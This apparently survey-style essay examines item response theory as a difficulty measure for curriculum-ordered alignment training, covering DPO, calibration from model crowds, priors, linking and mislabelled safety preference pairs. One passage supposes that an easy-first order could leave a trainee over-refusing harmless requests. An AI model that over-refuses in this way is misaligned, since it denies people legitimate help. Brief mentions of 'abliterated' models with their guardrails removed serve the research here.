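# Item response theory as a difficulty measure for curriculum-ordered alignment training

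## Item response theory, curricula and alignment training

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models from educational testing. IRT uses a table of which test-takers answered which questions correctly to estimate how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is. Georg Rasch published the simplest version in Copenhagen in 1960. More recently, researchers have applied IRT to AI models instead of students. A group of AI models, called the crowd, answers a set of items. Each item is one example, treated as a question that a model passes or fails. The results fill a response matrix with one row per model and one column per item.

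Curriculum learning means training a model on examples in a deliberate order, usually with the easy ones first. This requires a difficulty score for each example, which IRT provides. A natural experiment is to apply this to the examples that teach a language model how to behave. Many existing models would answer the examples, and IRT would be used to estimate each one's difficulty from the response matrix. A new model (the trainee) would then be trained on them from easiest to hardest.

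### Three forms of alignment training

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Alignment training comes afterwards and shapes how the model behaves, such as whether it follows instructions, tells the truth and refuses harmful requests. It is part of post-training, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (2026) lists nearly the same stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) applies all three in that order to an open reasoning model and reports gains at each stage.

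Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with good answers. It raises the probability the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer, so that the model learns to imitate it. For a safety example, the answer might be a polite refusal.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes its own responses rather than being given target answers. A grader scores the responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a program that checks a mathematical result, a reward model (a second network that predicts human judgements), or a language model using a rubric. Because the responses do not exist in advance, a curriculum can order only the prompts.

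Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked better than the other. In the older method, developers first fit a reward model $r$ using the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that an annotator prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function. They then use reinforcement learning to maximize $r$, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

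Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed both steps. The penalised problem has a known best solution, in which the probability of a response is proportional to its probability under the starting model times $e^{r/\beta}$. Turning that equation round expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two responses to the same prompt that term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on the pairs, known as the DPO loss:

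$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the better response, $y_l$ the worse one, and $N$ the number of preference pairs in the sum. The trainee gives response $y$ the probability $\pi(y\mid x)$. (Papers usually write $\pi_\theta$, but $\theta$ has a different meaning in IRT.) $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model taken after supervised fine-tuning. So $h(y)$ measures how far the trainee has raised the log-probability of a response above the reference model's value. $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss discourages departures from the reference model.

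At the first step the trainee and the reference model are identical, so $h$ is 0 for every response and every pair has the same loss, $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. The DPO loss therefore cannot sort preference pairs for a curriculum before training begins. Suppose that after some training the log-probability of the better response has risen by 10, that of the worse one has fallen by 10, and $\beta = 0.1$. The difference in $h$ is then 20, and the loss on that pair is $-\log\sigma(2)$, about 0.13. The gradient includes a factor that starts at 0.5 for every pair and has now dropped to about 0.12 for this one. DPO therefore already gives more weight to pairs that the trainee still gets wrong, and any order imposed by a curriculum is added to that weighting.

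### What a curriculum consists of

The idea of "starting small" with neural networks goes back at least to the early 1990s, but the name and the formal definition come from Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*. They begin with the distribution $P(z)$ of training examples that the model should eventually master, and give each example a weight $W_\lambda(z)$ between 0 and 1, where $\lambda$ runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. At each stage the trainee draws its examples from

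$$Q_\lambda(z) \propto W_\lambda(z)\,P(z).$$

The sequence is a curriculum if no example's weight ever falls, the data grow more varied (the entropy of $Q_\lambda$ rises), and every weight reaches 1 by the end. Read strictly, this definition excludes the simplest easy-first order, a single pass in which each example appears once and then drops out. Later work relaxed the conditions.

In one experiment, Bengio and colleagues trained a small network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart in 32-by-32-pixel images. The network trained first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then on the general shapes. Across 20 random starts, the best results came from spending the first 128 of 256 passes on the special cases. A network trained on both sets from the beginning did worse, so the gain did not come from the extra images. But the experimenters knew which shapes were simple because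 they had drawn them that way. For data in general, they conceded that "we have not defined what 'easy examples' meant".

That gap explains why the definition now has two parts. In *A Survey on Curriculum Learning*, Wang, Chen and Zhu (2020) divide a curriculum into a difficulty measure, which gives each example a number, and a scheduler, which sets when each example is used. IRT can supply only the difficulty measure, so an IRT-ordered curriculum may succeed or fail because of its scheduler.

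Wang and colleagues conclude that curricula help, but not always, and some of the studies they cover found that a hard-first order worked best. They suggest that an easy-first order might work by guiding the optimisation towards better solutions, or by leaving noisy and mislabelled examples, which tend to look hard, until late in training. The second explanation deserves attention with alignment data, where labels can be very bad. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had a language model check a widely used safety dataset, and it rated 82.2% of the supposedly better responses unsafe. A preference pair that looks hard in such a dataset may just be mislabelled.

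In *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP*, Toborek, Seiffarth and colleagues (2026) reviewed 107 strategies from 90 papers and found no agreement on which difficulty measure or scheduler suits which problem. They attribute this partly to differences in whose difficulty the measures capture. Sentence length and readability reflect what humans consider hard, while training loss reflects one model's current state and changes as that model learns. In their terms, an IRT estimate from a crowd depends on models and on the task, and it is global, meaning that each example gets one fixed value before training.

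### The item characteristic curve

The simplest IRT model is the Rasch model, also called the one-parameter or 1PL model. It gives the chance that a model with ability $\theta$ passes an item with difficulty $b$ as

$$P = \sigma(\theta - b).$$

An item characteristic curve plots $P$ against $\theta$ for a single item. It is S-shaped, rising from 0 to 1 and crossing 0.5 where $\theta = b$, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing it. The Rasch formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry assumption behind DPO, since both turn a difference between two numbers into a probability. However, Rasch compares a model with an item, while Bradley–Terry compares two responses.

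The two-parameter model (2PL) adds a discrimination $a$ for each item:

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)).$$

Discrimination, $a$, determines how steeply the curve rises around its midpoint, where its slope is $a/4$. If an item has $b = 0$, a model with $\theta = 1$ passes it with probability 0.73 when $a = 1$ and 0.95 when $a = 3$.

| Ability θ | Chance of passing, a = 1, b = 0 | Chance of passing, a = 3, b = 0 |
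|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The steep item separates models above zero from those below it almost without error, while the shallow one separates them only weakly. A negative $a$ would flip the curve, so that models higher on the scale pass less often. Many fits rule this out by requiring $a > 0$, including those in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), which applies these formulas to language models. The paper also includes a three-parameter version that sets a floor on the pass probability to account for lucky guesses.

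Under the two-parameter model, sorting items by $b$ does not give a training order that holds for every trainee. Rasch curves are copies of one another, shifted left or right, so they never cross, and an item that is easier for one trainee is easier for all of them. Two-parameter curves cross when their slopes differ, as with the shallow item above ($a = 1$, $b = 0$) and a steep one with $a = 3$ and $b = 0.3$. A trainee at $\theta = 0$ passes the shallow item with probability 0.50 and the steep one with probability 0.29, so the item with the higher $b$ is harder. At $\theta = 1$ the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.89, and the steep item is easier.

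In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted both IRT models to responses from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Item discriminations varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch assumption of equal discriminations on all eight.

"Ability" here can measure a tendency rather than a skill. Depending on the benchmark, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues score a pass when a model refuses a harmful request, answers a harmless request that looks harmful, or gives a truthful answer. A high $\theta$ on the first kind of benchmark means that the model refuses often. Abilities and difficulties are also relative. Only the difference $\theta - b$ enters the formula, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and a difficulty of 1.3 can be interpreted only by knowing which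 respondents and items set the scale.

### Why curriculum builders want it

The main attraction of IRT is that it measures example difficulty and model ability on the same scale. Lalor and Yu (2020), in *Dynamic Data Selection for Curriculum Learning via Ability Estimation*, point out that a proxy such as sentence length may be unrelated to difficulty for a given task, and that examples which look hard to a person may be easy for a model. They instead estimate the model's ability $\theta$ at each epoch and train only on examples whose IRT difficulty $b$ satisfies $b \le \theta$, which the model has at least an even chance of getting right. *A Psychology-based Unified Dynamic Framework for Curriculum Learning* (2024) gives an example of four questions with difficulties 1.3, 1.7, 0.1 and 2.1 and a model with ability 1.5. Lalor and Yu's rule would select the first and third questions and hold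 back the others until the model's ability had risen enough. Sentence length provides no such cut-off because a model's ability can't be measured in words.

The other attraction of item response theory is that it draws on many models. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* that a single model's confidence can be a poor guide even to its own abilities, and they prefer the pattern of passes and fails across thousands of models. The models need not have answered the same items, because their estimated abilities stay comparable when their raw pass rates would not.

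The drawback is that an item most models fail may be trivial for the one in training. For this reason, Kumar and colleagues instead measured difficulty by how close the trainee's responses came to the safe answer before training, so that the order would fit that model and its particular biases. Which measure is better depends on how closely the trainee resembles the models used to estimate difficulty.

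### What remains open

An IRT order takes a lot of computation because many models have to answer every item. To be worth using, it has to train a better model than an order that takes less computation, such as one sorted by the trainee's loss or by a hand-made rule, and not just beat random shuffling. The same is true of any curriculum, but alignment data also raises the question of whether the order changes which values the trainee learns first, which has little counterpart in arithmetic or translation. Suppose the models' responses show that refusing blunt requests for weapons instructions is easy and that answering an innocent question about killing a computer process is hard. An easy-first order would then teach refusal well before the exceptions, and the trainee might spend the early part of its training, or longer, over-refusing, which means declining harmless requests because they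 look harmful.

There is no direct evidence on either question. Kordi and colleagues trained models on one band of IRT difficulty at a time, but left open whether a curriculum built on such scores would help models generalise from one difficulty level to others. Their data were also reasoning and knowledge questions rather than alignment data. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a model on alignment data in order of IRT difficulty.

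The case therefore rests on related studies, each covering part of the combination. Lalor and Yu ordered training data by IRT difficulties estimated from a crowd's responses, but for sentence classification. *ZPD Detector* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the Rasch formula to select fine-tuning data for medical, mathematical and agricultural questions, but takes the difficulties from one model's loss instead of a crowd's responses. The closest use of IRT within reinforcement learning is in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026). It treats the criteria of a grading rubric as items and uses the fitted parameters to set the reward for each response, but does not change the order of the prompts. The method gained 1.7 points over the standard reward, with one training run per condition.

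Work on ordering preference pairs has not used IRT. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) treats pairs with nearly equal ratings as difficult, and *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) scores the prompt and the responses separately. In alignment training, Kumar and colleagues come closest to an IRT-based curriculum. They order safety data from easy to hard, but estimate difficulty only from the model being trained.

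## Estimating difficulty and discrimination from many models

Calibration estimates a difficulty and a discrimination for every item from a response matrix. It first requires a rule for what counts as a pass. Unlike a mathematics problem, an alignment example usually has no answer to check against, and the choice of scoring rule affects the estimated parameters.

### Scoring an alignment example

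The most direct method is to send the prompt to every model in the group and have a judge mark the responses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this for eight safety benchmarks. They collected one response per model and prompt at temperature zero, where a model picks its most probable token at each step, and used each benchmark's prescribed judge. Some of these judges are crude. AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, uses string matching, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, uses a similarity score with a threshold.

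Noise in the judge's scores affects the item parameters, so an item can have low discrimination simply because its judge is unreliable. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from the same models again, the scores changed on a median of 2.8% of items under a stable classifier, but on 25% under TruthfulQA's similarity score. If these changes were random flips spread evenly over the items, a 25% disagreement between two runs would mean that about 15% of the scores in each run were wrong and that every item characteristic curve was about 29% flatter at its midpoint.

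A preference pair needs no judge. Kumar and colleagues count a pair as ranked correctly when the model gives the better response the higher log-probability:

$$\log\pi(y_w\mid x) > \log\pi(y_l\mid x).$$

They used this rule to test their trained models, but it would work just as well for filling a response matrix. It leaves out the reference model of the DPO loss, which is convenient when the models being compared don't share one. The rule does require access to each model's probabilities, which many commercial models don't expose. It also favours short responses, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens and each token lowers it. A pair with a long, careful refusal and a curt harmful answer may look hard because of length alone.

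*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) scores preference pairs differently, by showing the candidate responses to 114 models, six of them dedicated reward models, and recording which response each one picks. A pass under this rule means that the model recognises the better response, but the model may still be unlikely to write it. For example, a model can pick the refusal when it sees both options and still comply when it gets the prompt alone. For a DPO curriculum, the log-probability rule is probably the better match because it uses the probabilities that DPO changes.

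Graded scores need a cut-off to turn them into passes and fails. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) took graded judgements from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, and counted a response as a pass only if the judge had put it in the highest safety category. The choice of cut-off can greatly change an item's estimated difficulty. Suppose 60% of models get the top mark on a prompt, another 30% get the next mark down, and every model has ability 0. The prompt's Rasch difficulty is −0.41 if only the top mark counts as a pass and −2.20 if both marks do. Two datasets with different cut-offs therefore need some correction before their items can be ranked together.

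Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that a cutoff discards information about severity. One way to keep more of it is to fit the item parameters to probabilities instead of passes and fails. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) does this and reports that adding models with probability responses sharpens the item parameter estimates more than adding the same number of models with binary responses. The experiments assume little noise in the probability responses, which may not be true of a judge's confidence in a borderline refusal.

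### From artificial crowds to existing models

Educational tests rarely have more than 100 questions, each answered by hundreds or thousands of people, but training sets are far larger. In *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019) proposed replacing the people with an artificial crowd. They trained 1,000 small recurrent networks for each of two tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and judging whether a film review is positive. To keep the networks from making nearly the same mistakes, they gave each one a random subset of the training data, with some of the labels deliberately wrong. This produced the wide range of abilities that IRT needs.

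Lalor and colleagues also had answers from 1,000 human workers for a sample of the items. The difficulties estimated from people and from networks had a rank correlation of 0.41 on the inference task and 0.33 on the sentiment task. With a more complex network, the correlations rose to 0.50 and 0.39. When they split the human workers into two halves, the difficulties from the halves correlated at 0.99, so noise in the human answers does not explain the weaker agreement between people and networks.

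*A Psychology-based Unified Dynamic Framework for Curriculum Learning* points out that corrupting labels yields only one kind of variation. Its crowd consists of pretrained language models with different architectures, each fine-tuned for one, three or five passes over a separate validation set before it answers the training examples.

More recent work mostly uses existing models. Spagliardi and colleagues reused HELM Safety results for 77 to 82 models on four benchmarks, and queried 29 models themselves on two more. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) fitted IRT models to public results for 72 models on HELM and 451 on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Leaderboard data are free but cover only benchmark questions, so anyone who wants difficulties for training examples has to query models on those examples.

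Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran the largest calibration of safety items so far. They sent 5,255 prompts to as many as 192 chat models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. The models ranged from 1 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. After removing items that no model had answered and items on which every model got the same score, they had 5,067 left.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Judge | Usable items |
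|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | 520 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 296 |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | 438 |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | 802 |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | 676 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | 1,318 |
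| Health-ORSC | Harm that depends on context | String matching | 200 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Similarity score | 817 |

They fitted a separate two-parameter model to each benchmark, so each benchmark has its own difficulty scale. These are test items, but the procedure would be the same for training data.

### The likelihood and how to maximise it

Let $x_{mj}$ be 1 if model $m$ passes item $j$ and 0 if it fails, and let $P_{mj}$ be the pass probability that the IRT model gives for that combination. The likelihood of the whole response matrix is

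$$L = \prod_m \prod_j P_{mj}^{\,x_{mj}}\,(1-P_{mj})^{1-x_{mj}}.$$

Calibration searches for parameters that make $L$ large. Multiplying the terms together assumes that responses are independent given the abilities and item parameters. Paraphrased prompts break this assumption, because a model that mishandles one version will tend to mishandle the other for the same reason. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that this problem remains even though language models carry no memory from one prompt to the next. It matters in practice because alignment datasets often contain many variants of one request.

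The likelihood also doesn't determine the scale. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination leaves all probabilities unchanged, as does adding the same constant to every ability and difficulty. Most fits remove both ambiguities by assuming that abilities have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The standard method in educational testing is marginal maximum likelihood, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use. It sets the individual abilities aside at first, and averages over all the values they could take:

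$$L(a,b) = \prod_m \int \Big[\prod_j P_j(\theta)^{x_{mj}}\,(1-P_j(\theta))^{1-x_{mj}}\Big]\,\varphi(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

where $P_j(\theta)$ is the curve of item $j$ and $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The usual algorithm starts from a rough guess at the item parameters and works out, for each model, how plausible each ability on a grid of values is. It then refits every item's curve, counting each model at each ability in proportion to that plausibility, and repeats both steps until the parameters stop moving. Afterwards it holds the items fixed and estimates each model's ability.

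Variational inference scales better to large training sets. It approximates the joint distribution of all the unknowns with independent normal distributions, one for each ability and one for each difficulty, and adjusts their means and variances to match the true distribution as closely as possible. On a set of human responses, Lalor and colleagues found that the root mean square difference between the two methods was 0.158 for difficulties and 0.154 for abilities. These differences are small on a scale where abilities typically spread over a few units, but they could still swap neighbouring items when items are ordered by difficulty.

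Their software, py-irt, is still in use. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted two-parameter models with it, and their whole analysis took an hour or two on ordinary processors. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* uses it for the Rasch model but fits the richer models by maximum a posteriori estimation, which looks for the most plausible set of values given the data and prior assumptions. So fitting takes little compute, and nearly all of the resources go into collecting the responses.

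### Infinite estimates and priors

When the test-takers are models instead of students, there are usually far more items than test-takers, with thousands of items and perhaps one or two hundred models. With so few models, some items will by chance split them perfectly by ability, so that every model above some level passes and every model below it fails. Suppose an item has $b = 0$ and the models are all at either $\theta = 1$, where they pass, or $\theta = -1$, where they fail. Each response then contributes $\log\sigma(a)$ to the log-likelihood, which is −0.31 for $a = 1$, −0.05 for $a = 3$ and −0.00005 for $a = 10$. Increasing $a$ always improves the fit, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of $a$ is infinite, even though the item may not be unusually discriminating. A few more models near the middle of the scale would probably have included an exception to the split, which would have made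 the estimate finite.

An item's difficulty estimate $b$ diverges when all models pass it or all fail it. If every model passes, lowering $b$ raises every pass probability and always improves the fit, so the estimate goes to negative infinity. It goes to positive infinity for an item that every model fails. Evaluators can drop such items because they don't help tell models apart. In Land and Bikel's data, every generative model gave the same answer on 1,685 of 20,986 items, and safety items made up a large share of these. Their filters removed 359 of the 1,050 pairs in the easiest safety subset of RM-Bench, a test set for reward models. A curriculum builder still has to place those pairs, most obviously at the start, but the response matrix gives no order among them.

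Priors keep the estimates finite. A prior states which parameter values are plausible before any data come in, and the fit balances it against the responses. This can hide how little information the data contain. Under the Rasch model, with every model at $\theta = 0$ and a standard normal prior on $b$, an item that every model passes gets a difficulty of −2.1 with 20 models and −3.2 with 77. The prior and the number of models determine both values.

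Priors make discrimination estimates more reliable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their crowd into two random halves and calibrated each separately. They then picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the other. Without priors, the items kept 28% of it on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Some drop is inevitable because items rank highest on noisy estimates partly by luck, but a loss of 62 to 72% means that most of the apparent discrimination was luck. With a log-normal prior on discrimination and a normal prior on the intercept ($-ab$), the figures rose to 68% and 76%. The check covers only discrimination, whereas a curriculum would sort mainly by difficulty.

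Noisy slopes also matter when choosing between the Rasch model and the two-parameter model. Statistical tests rejected the Rasch model on all eight benchmarks, and the two-parameter model also scores better on all eight under the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Under the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises them more heavily, the Rasch model scores better on seven of the eight. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalty, and the tenfold spread in discriminations does suggest real variation. But a few hundred to 1,300 additional slopes are a lot to estimate from about 170 models. Although there is good evidence that the slopes differ, the slope of any particular item is much less certain, which makes an order that depends on it uncertain too.

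### Linking separate calibrations

Because the scale is relative, the same pass rate can imply different difficulties. Suppose that 75% of a crowd pass an item and that all its models have the same ability $\theta$. The Rasch model then gives

$$b = \theta - \log\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \theta - 1.10.$$

If a quarter of the models fail an item, its difficulty is −1.10 when the models have ability $\theta = 0$ and −0.10 when they have ability $\theta = 1$, since an item that a quarter of stronger models fail must be harder. But each calibration normally sets the average ability of its own group of models to 0. Calibrating the two groups separately would therefore give both items a difficulty of −1.10, and anyone who merged the datasets would treat the items as equally difficult although they differ by a full unit.

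Shared items solve this problem. If both crowds answer the same 50 prompts, and the difficulties of these prompts average −0.6 in the weaker crowd's calibration and −1.6 in the stronger crowd's, the stronger crowd's scale is one unit too low. Adding 1 to all of its difficulties puts both sets on one scale and moves the second item from −1.10 to its correct value of −0.10. Under the two-parameter model, the spread of the shared difficulties has to match as well, so the difficulties must be rescaled as well as shifted. This works only if the shared items behave the same way in both crowds. Models that appear in both crowds can also be used to link the scales.

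Without such a link, the published difficulty estimates for safety items can't be pooled. Spagliardi and colleagues calibrated HarmBench on 77 models and SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice safety questions, on 29. They warn that the parameters are specific to the models used to estimate them and "should not be interpreted as intrinsic properties of the items themselves".

### How the crowd can mislead

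Many of the available models are closely related. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, 36 come from Alibaba's Qwen family and 19 from Mistral AI. Two catalogue entries agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with itself on a repeat run, probably because both served the same weights. The likelihood treats each model as an independent test-taker, which can distort the difficulty estimates. For example, if five of ten unrelated models at $\theta = 0$ pass an item, its difficulty is $b = 0$. Adding ten fine-tunes of one model that passed, all of which also pass, raises the pass rate to 75% and lowers the difficulty to −1.10, although we have learned nothing new about the item.

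Jo and colleagues observed the effect in real data. When they calibrated on OpenAI's models alone, many items came out as very easy or very hard, and the difficulties spread out more evenly as they added models from other companies. They found the same pattern with many random forest classifiers trained to predict people's incomes. The problem is hard to detect from the fitted model because, when related models fail an item together, a higher difficulty for that item accounts for the failures and leaves no suspicious correlation in the residuals (the gaps between the responses and the fitted probabilities).

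Removing near-duplicate models helps. Land and Bikel left out models so that no two had pass-fail patterns correlated at 0.8 or above, though they concede that the effective number of independent test-takers is still below 114. Family membership may be a poor guide to which models to remove. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested up to 15 small models on estimating rough quantities, and found that errors were not distinguishably more correlated among models from the same family than among the rest. Errors were correlated across models in general, with coefficients between 0.41 and 0.83 on four datasets. Numerical estimates are very different from refusals, but if safety behavior is similarly correlated, even models drawn from many companies will provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

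A group of finished chat models has a different weakness, probably the more serious one for a curriculum. These models have already had alignment training and pass nearly everything, so a handful of failures determines the whole difficulty order. On a set of red-teaming prompts from Anthropic, 67 of the 77 models that Spagliardi and colleagues studied gave safe responses more than 95% of the time. Under the Rasch model with every ability at 0 and no prior, one more failure moves an item's difficulty from −4.33 (76 of 77 models pass) to −3.62 (75 pass).

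The model being trained starts at the opposite end of the ability scale from the models used to estimate difficulty. Kumar and colleagues trained "abliterated" models, whose built-in safety guardrails had been removed. Such a model may fail most of the items that the estimating models pass, and their responses contain almost no information about which of those items it would find easier. The difficulty order is therefore least reliable for the easiest items, which an easy-first curriculum presents first.

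The likely remedy is to add weak test-takers, such as abliterated models, base models that have had no alignment training, and early checkpoints of the model being trained. Lalor and colleagues used wrong labels to produce weak test-takers for their artificial crowd. Base models would need careful scoring, because rambling in response to a harmful request without answering it is not really a refusal.

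Calibrations also go out of date. As models improve, more items reach the ceiling, and each new crowd of models must be linked to the old scale. Models behind an API may also change without notice. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found one whose scores differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items. They put the expected variation from resampling at 2.0% but also report a median variation of 25% between repeated collections on that benchmark, so it is hard to tell how much of the 33.6% reflects a real change in the model.

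Contamination is another problem. Popular alignment datasets are public, so newer models may have trained on them, and an item can look easy because the models used to estimate its difficulty have already seen its label. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the labels they had flagged as wrong, against 38% for comparable models. They could not tell whether it had trained on those labels or only overfitted to the benchmarks. Either would affect a curriculum similarly, since the model being trained has seen neither the labels nor the benchmarks.

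### Mislabelled pairs

Contaminated labels make items look easy, while reversed labels usually make them look hard. If the pass probability under the correct label is $\sigma(a(\theta-b))$, then under the reversed label it is

$$1 - \sigma(a(\theta-b)) = \sigma(-a(\theta-b)).$$

Reversing a pair's label leaves its difficulty $b$ unchanged but flips the sign of its discrimination $a$, so a fit that allows negative values of $a$ can expose the error. The Rasch model fixes $a$ at 1, so a reversed label can change only its estimate of $b$. For example, 88% of models at $\theta = 0$ correctly rank a pair with $b = -2$, one of the easiest in the dataset. With the label reversed, only 12% pass, and the Rasch model estimates the difficulty as +2, which places the pair among the hardest.

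*β³-IRT* (2019), which introduced a variant of IRT, found that most items with negative discrimination in small artificial datasets had wrong labels. When discrimination was held fixed, these items came out as difficult instead. The survey *Annotation Error Detection* (2022) cites a similar finding by Rodriguez and colleagues, that negative discrimination is associated with annotation errors. The default settings of py-irt, like many other fits, force discrimination ($a$) to be positive, so current practice tends to make pairs with reversed labels look difficult. An easy-first order would then present these pairs at the end of training.

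Land and Bikel built a more sensitive detector of wrong labels. They fitted each item's curve twice, once with an upper limit of 1, so that strong enough models match the label, and once with an upper limit of 0, so that they never do. If the second version fits better, the label is suspect. Of the 200 most suspect items, 95% were mislabelled according to GPT-5.4, which they used to combine the verdicts of several strong models. When items were ranked by low discrimination in an ordinary two-parameter fit instead, the figure was 72.5%. The method flagged between 4% and 7% of the items in the safety subsets. It cannot distinguish a wrong label from a hard item on which strong models agree on a plausible wrong answer, so Land and Bikel recommend using it to choose which items to review, not to relabel them automatically.

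Two popular safety datasets have label problems on another scale. PKU-SafeRLHF is the one in which GPT-4o-mini, the judge that Kumar and colleagues used, rated 82.2% of the better or "chosen" responses unsafe. In the other, the single-turn part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, it rated 87.2% of the "rejected" responses safe. Kumar and colleagues call the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF "effectively inverted". Their own counts point to something else. Together with the share of pairs that passed their filter, the percentages determine the full breakdown:

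| Classification of the pair | PKU-SafeRLHF (43,452 pairs) | HH-RLHF (49,388 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Truly reversed pairs are rare. The judge agreed with human annotators on 93% of the 200 model responses used to check it, so figures as small as 0.3% and 1.8% are within its margin of error. Most of the problems come from a mismatch between what the labels mean and what safety training needs. "Chosen" in PKU-SafeRLHF means the safer of two responses, even if both are harmful, and "rejected" in HH-RLHF means the less helpful one.

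When both responses in a pair are harmful, a model's safety may have little to do with which it prefers, so discrimination should be low and the difficulty close to meaningless. Pairs with two safe responses mostly measure helpfulness. Some of them penalize refusal. In one HH-RLHF example, the prompt asks for a senator's home address, the chosen response offers to help, and the rejected one declines. Stricter models are more likely to fail that item, which gives the item negative discrimination on a scale of refusal.

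Relying on IRT alone to detect these problems would be risky. Negative discrimination exposes bad labels only when there are few of them, as *β³-IRT* cautions, because the good labels are needed to identify the able models. If most pairs in a dataset measure something other than safety, the fitted "ability" will be that other thing, and the good pairs may look wrong. Filtering before calibration is safer, but it can discard most of the data. Kumar and colleagues' filter kept only 10,931 of 92,840 pairs.

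### Cost, and predicting parameters from text

Spagliardi and colleagues paid about $100 to have 29 models answer 12,708 multiple-choice questions, or around 370,000 responses in total. At that price, 100 models could answer the 10,931 filtered pairs for about $300 and all 92,840 for about $2,500. Multiple-choice answers are very short, so the cost per item could be many times higher if the models have to write full responses and a second model has to judge them. *A Psychology-based Unified Dynamic Framework for Curriculum Learning* treats calibration as a one-time expense shared by later training runs, which is reasonable as long as the difficulties stay valid and the next model to be trained resembles the last.

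The models do not all need to answer the same items, so a builder could give each one a random third of the data and reduce inference by two thirds. But with fewer responses per item, perfect separation and unanimous results become more common, and the priors influence the estimates more.

Another way to save money is to calibrate a sample of questions and predict the remaining parameters from the text. Educational researchers have worked on this for years, because trying out questions on students is slow and expensive. Early systems used word frequencies, and later ones did better with pretrained language models. In *Estimating IRT Parameters from Text via an ICC-Based Supervised and Contrastive Loss*, Hori, Itamiya and colleagues had IRT estimates for only 2,024 school questions, so they added 263,271 pairs of questions whose course labels, such as beginner and advanced, indicated which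 question was harder. A fixed text encoder turns each question into a list of numbers, and a small network predicts $a$ and $b$ from them. The loss compares whole item characteristic curves instead of treating $a$ and $b$ as separate targets.

On 524 new questions, this method predicted students' answers with 2.02% lower cross-entropy (a measure of prediction error) than the same kind of network trained on $a$ and $b$ separately. This supports the new loss, but it does not establish how close Hori and colleagues' parameter estimates are to those a real calibration would have given.

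The method would apply fairly directly to alignment data. A crowd could calibrate a few thousand pairs, and existing severity ratings could supply rough comparisons for the rest. Difficulty may be harder to predict for alignment prompts than for school questions, because whether a request is harmful can depend on one word, as with killing a process and killing a person. A text encoder may represent two such prompts almost identically even though they differ greatly in difficulty.

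## Whether values fit on one difficulty scale

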